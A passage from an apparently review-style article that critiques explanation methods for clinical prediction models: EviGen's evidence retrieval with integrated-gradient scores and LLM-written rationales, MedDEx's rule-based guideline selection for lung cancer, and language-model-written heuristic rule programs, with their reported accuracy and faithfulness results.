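It is also unclear how much scheduled sampling contributed to the agreement. Removing it lowered macro F1 to 57.3 but barely changed how closely the rationales resembled the reference texts, and the researchers did not report the agreement rating for that version. According to their formula, the model has to reproduce the rationale for the correct label even when the prompt contains a wrong prediction, which could teach it to ignore the label in the prompt when it writes.

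More agreement between the rationale and the recommendation could even make errors harder to notice. In the infant's case, the reference answer was to go to the emergency department immediately, so the rationale was right and the recommendation was wrong. The contradiction would have given a nurse who noticed it a reason to stop, but a rationale that defended waiting 24 hours would not have.

### Selecting the evidence before writing about it

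*EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, EviGen, in which a separate model makes the prediction and the language model writes only about what that model used. EviGen estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year of leaving hospital, or a young child's chance of later being diagnosed with autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The children's records averaged more than 100,000 tokens, too long for a doctor to reread at each visit.

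EviGen splits the notes into 200-token passages and represents each passage and each diagnosis code as a list of numbers. The predictor has a set of queries, also lists of numbers, and each query retrieves the four closest passages or codes. Training on known outcomes moves the queries towards material that helps predict the outcome. A gate switches off queries that do not match the patient's record as a whole, and the predictor combines what the remaining queries retrieve into a probability.

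EviGen then uses a method called integrated gradients to calculate how much each passage contributed. Let F be the predictor's output, x the retrieved passages and x′ a neutral baseline. The score for passage i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

summed over the numbers that represent the passage. The calculation moves from the baseline to the real input in small steps and adds up the passage's effect on the output along the way. A positive score means that the passage raised the estimated risk.

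A language model receives the probability and the highest-scoring passages. For each passage, it writes a summary, an exact quotation with the number of the source note, a short piece of reasoning and the score. In a simplified example, the predicted probability of ADHD is 0.8417, and the form lists two factors:

| | Family history | Premature birth |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "Family history includes ADD / ADHD in his brother, father, and sister." | "male (ex-32 weeker)" |
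| Reasoning | A strong family history makes a diagnosis more likely. | Birth before 34 weeks is a recognised risk factor because it alters the development of white matter and of circuits for executive control. |
| Score | +0.3614 | +0.2847 |

By these scores, the family history contributed about 1.27 times as much to the predictor's output as the premature birth did. But a doctor can't subtract 0.3614 from 0.8417 to find the child's risk without the family history, because a score is not a change in probability. The instructions to the language model state this and give +1.2744 as an example score, which is too large to be a change in probability. To find the risk without the family history, someone would have to remove that passage and run the predictor again.

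The reasoning has a much weaker connection to the prediction. The predictor learned which passages go with a later diagnosis, and nothing in the example shows that it represents white matter or executive control. The language model added that explanation after receiving the score, and its instructions require the conclusion to match the score's sign. If premature birth had received a negative score, the language model would have had to explain why it lowered the risk.

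The language model is also instructed to present standard template text as a sign of the patient's engagement with healthcare. So if the predictor has relied on this text, the form will still show a plausible-sounding reason. The form has no field for outside evidence, so a doctor who doubts that premature birth is a recognised risk factor has no source to check.

The best evidence that the selected passages matter comes from the mortality task, where the five highest-scoring passages were, on average, nearly enough to make the prediction. Li and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the system gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. The predictor's AUC was 0.868 with only those five passages, compared with 0.871 for the full system and 0.661 with five passages chosen by an ordinary text search.

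The researchers did not delete individual passages to see whether each was needed for a particular patient. They also did not report this test for ADHD, where about nine active queries can retrieve up to 36 items and the evaluated forms displayed five.

### How well EviGen works

The table compares EviGen's AUC with that of language models that read the record directly or searched it.

| | Death within a year | Autism | ADHD |
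|---|---|---|---|
| Best language model without training on outcomes | 0.831 | 0.691 | 0.615 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on outcomes, with up to 32,000 tokens of each record | 0.881 | 0.663 | 0.560 |
| EviGen | 0.871 | 0.730 | 0.704 |

EviGen did best on the two tasks with long records. Its accuracy in predicting ADHD is still modest, since about 30% of the time it would rank a child who was later diagnosed below one who was not.

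Li and colleagues then ran 22 automatic checks on each five-factor rationale. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited note, and GPT-4o judged whether the reasoning followed from the quotation without adding facts. They call the result faithfulness, but the checks test whether the text is grounded, not whether the prediction depended on the factor.

On the ADHD records, 65.4% of the rationales that Llama-3.1-70B wrote from EviGen's evidence passed every check, compared with 53.0% when it used an ordinary text search. EviGen had the higher pass rate in 11 of 12 such comparisons. The exception was GPT-4o-mini on the same records, with 60.8% for EviGen and 68.7% for the text search. EviGen's best pass rate in any combination was 68.3%, so even then about a third of the rationales failed at least one check. But the standard is strict. If a rationale had an independent 98%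 chance of passing each of the 22 checks, it would have only a 64% chance of passing them all.

The "exact" quotation check accepts any quotation that scores at least 90 out of 100 for similarity. A copy of "Potassium rose from 4.8 to 5.9 mmol/L in three days" with one wrong digit would score about 98 and pass.

A second language model, the verifier, checks the finished rationale for unreliable steps. In one mortality case, it flagged a claim about "declining exercise tolerance" because the quotation mentioned only changes in weight. The researchers trained it on rationales they had corrupted, and it separated corrupted steps from sound ones almost perfectly. It was less accurate on naturally occurring errors. The verifier ranked ten rationales for each of 300 patients, and GPT-4o rated the reasoning consistent in 42% of those ranked last and 54% of the rest. Rationales ranked first were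 rated consistent no more often than those ranked third.

The usability pilot involved seven medical students, who rated three formats for the same 20 patients.

| | Average rating (1–5) | Trust (1–5) | Standard usability scale (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EviGen rationale | 3.49 | 3.12 | 70.0 |
| Prediction with an ordinary written explanation | 3.34 | 3.10 | 83.6 |
| Prediction with the selected passages and scores only | 2.71 | 2.95 | 30.7 |

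Six of the seven students preferred EviGen. But they had no access to the patients' records and had to assume the predictions and quotations were correct, so the pilot can't show whether the format helps anyone catch an error. The format they liked least was the closest to what the predictor had used. Much of EviGen's appeal seems to come from the text the language model adds, which has the weakest connection to the prediction.

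### Letting written rules decide

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, go further by having a fixed program, rather than the language model, choose the guideline pathway. In their system, MedDEx, the language model extracts facts from the record, the program applies the guideline's rules to them, and the language model writes a treatment plan from the part of the guideline the program selected.

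In one case, surgeons had removed a 1.8 cm lung tumour with a mutation in the EGFR gene, and one of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer. The language model recorded these facts, and the program used them to calculate the stage, T1bN1M0, where T describes the tumour, N the lymph nodes and M any distant spread. The program then checked a fixed list of conditions and selected the guideline for treatment after surgery, because the cancer had not spread to distant organs and the patient had already had surgery intended to cure it. The language model wrote a plan for at least three years of osimertinib, a drug that targets the mutation, which was also the treating doctor's choice.

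The program selected the guideline by following the recorded path, so the record is faithful by construction, like MYCIN's record of executed rules. Suppose the lisinopril system used the rule "if the patient takes an ACE inhibitor and potassium is above 5.5, withhold the ACE inhibitor". The rule has no condition about the ward-round plan, so the plan could affect the decision only by changing one of the extracted facts. A developer could also test the effect of potassium without 100 runs, because changing the extracted value to 4.8 would always stop the rule from applying.

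To compare rules with free reasoning, the researchers gave the program and a language model the same extracted facts and the correct cancer stages. Each had to choose one of nine treatment scenarios. The table shows how often the choice matched the scenario inferred from the treating doctor's plan.

| Who chose the scenario | All cases | Cancer with distant spread |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 4.9% |
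| Language model with the guideline's rules for choosing | 59.5% | 49.1% |
| The same, with chain of thought | 58.3% | 52.1% |
| Rule program | 79.9% | 86.8% |

With chain of thought, the language model picked the right broad group of scenarios as often as the program did (94.2%), so most of its extra errors came from confusing related scenarios. Adding nine worked examples lowered its exact-match rate to 35.4%.

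Reasons taken from the rules also scored better than reasons the model wrote. A language model judge gave explanations that named the rule behind each part of the cancer stage an average of 70.8 out of 100. The extracting model's own explanations scored 46.5 when paired with the same calculated stages, although some of them may have supported a different stage.

On MEGA-CDP, a set of 7,458 cases built from guideline decision trees, MedDEx using Qwen3-8B scored 96.3 out of 100 for agreement between its conclusions and the reference, and the best alternative scored 83.7. MedDEx took 15 seconds per case, while a system in which several copies of the model exchange messages about the patient took 211 seconds. On multiple-choice questions, MedDEx's lead was less than half a point.

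These comparisons used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The leading commercial models of late 2026 are far more capable and may follow written rules much better, so the gap in the table may not apply to them. The reference answers for lung cancer came from a keyword search of doctors' plans, not from an independent panel, and a doctor may have had good reasons to depart from the guideline.

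### Errors in the extracted facts

A rule program can only be as accurate as the facts it receives. In the English lung cancer records, MedDEx with Qwen2.5-7B got T right in 52.5% of cases, N in 70.8% and M in 67.4%. It got all three right in 26.9% of cases, close to the roughly 25% expected if the errors were independent. The program's choice of scenario matched the doctor's plan in 67.0% of cases when it had to use facts and stages worked out from the record. With the same rules, the figure fell to 24.7% when the program received a free-text summary and the language model's own guess at the stage.

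When the facts are wrong, the path still faithfully records the decision based on them, but a reviewer who corrects one can see immediately whether the decision changes. Missing facts are harder to handle. The tested version filled some gaps with default values, so a path could contain a finding that nobody had recorded.

Rules also cover only the parts of a guideline that someone has programmed. If the lisinopril rule has no condition for potassium tablets, the program will ignore them, and the path will accurately record a poor decision. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted MedDEx's rules, and the researchers checked them against the guidelines, but no independent clinicians validated them. A rule copied incorrectly from a guideline would look like any other rule in the path.

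The last link, from the path to the written plan, is also unproved. The language model chooses when the rules allow several options, and it writes the details of treatment. In English, the Qwen2.5-7B version's plans averaged 65.5 out of 100 for agreement with the doctors' plans, even when the correct stage was supplied. Lu, Guo and colleagues do not report how often a plan strayed outside the scenario that the program had selected. A rationale for a drug or dose could therefore be unfaithful even when the path leading to it is exact.

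### Rules that a language model writes

Where no guideline exists, a language model can write the rules itself. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for yes-or-no predictions from structured data, such as whether a person has depression, based on blood measurements. The language model receives statistical summaries of the training data and a table of medical suggestions that it generated earlier, including possible thresholds. It writes a short program, then makes small revisions based on examples the program got wrong. Software selects the version that performs best on separate validation data, and that version runs without the language model.

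Some of these programs follow a sequence of questions. Others add up points:

score = Σ wᵣψᵣ(x),

where ψᵣ(x) is 1 if the patient meets condition r and 0 otherwise, and wᵣ is the number of points for that condition. Suppose an age of 65 or over is worth two points, a systolic blood pressure below 90 is worth three, and the program predicts a complication at four points or more. A 70-year-old with a pressure of 85 scores five. Without the age points the score would be three, and without the blood pressure points it would be two, so the prediction needs both findings. A doctor can work this out by hand, which is not possible with EviGen's scores.

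This transparency can reduce accuracy. The table compares the rule programs with XGBoost, a standard prediction method that combines many decision trees and is much harder to inspect. Half of the test patients had the outcome, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Task | Training cases | Rule program | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome in critical care | 10 | 64.1% | 51.9% |
| Outcome in critical care | 3,000 | 70.5% | 75.2% |
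| Depression | 10 | 53.3% | 52.9% |
| Depression | 3,000 | 56.1% | 67.1% |

The researchers describe the overall performance as comparable to that of leading methods, which is generous for depression. They rely heavily on the F1 score, and the rule programs scored between 0.587 and 0.623 on depression across the different amounts of training data. This is lower than the 0.667 that a program would score on these balanced tests by answering "yes" for everyone.

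Each branch of a program has a comment that gives a medical reason. Comments are skipped when the program runs, so deleting one cannot change a prediction. The faithful reason for a prediction is therefore the condition in the code, not the medical comment beside it. The automatic checks cover the program's form and whether it loads, but not whether the medical reasons are correct. A revision might move an age threshold from 65 to 62 only because this fixes some prediction errors on the training data, while the comment gives a physiological explanation for 62.

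The rules also depend on which language model writes them. In a comparison of seven model configurations, the programs from GPT-5.5 correctly classified 90% of people with depression but only 19% of people without it, while other models produced more balanced programs from the same data. Two programs could therefore make opposite predictions for the same patient. Both would faithfully record the conditions they applied, but there would be no guideline in either program to determine which prediction is right.
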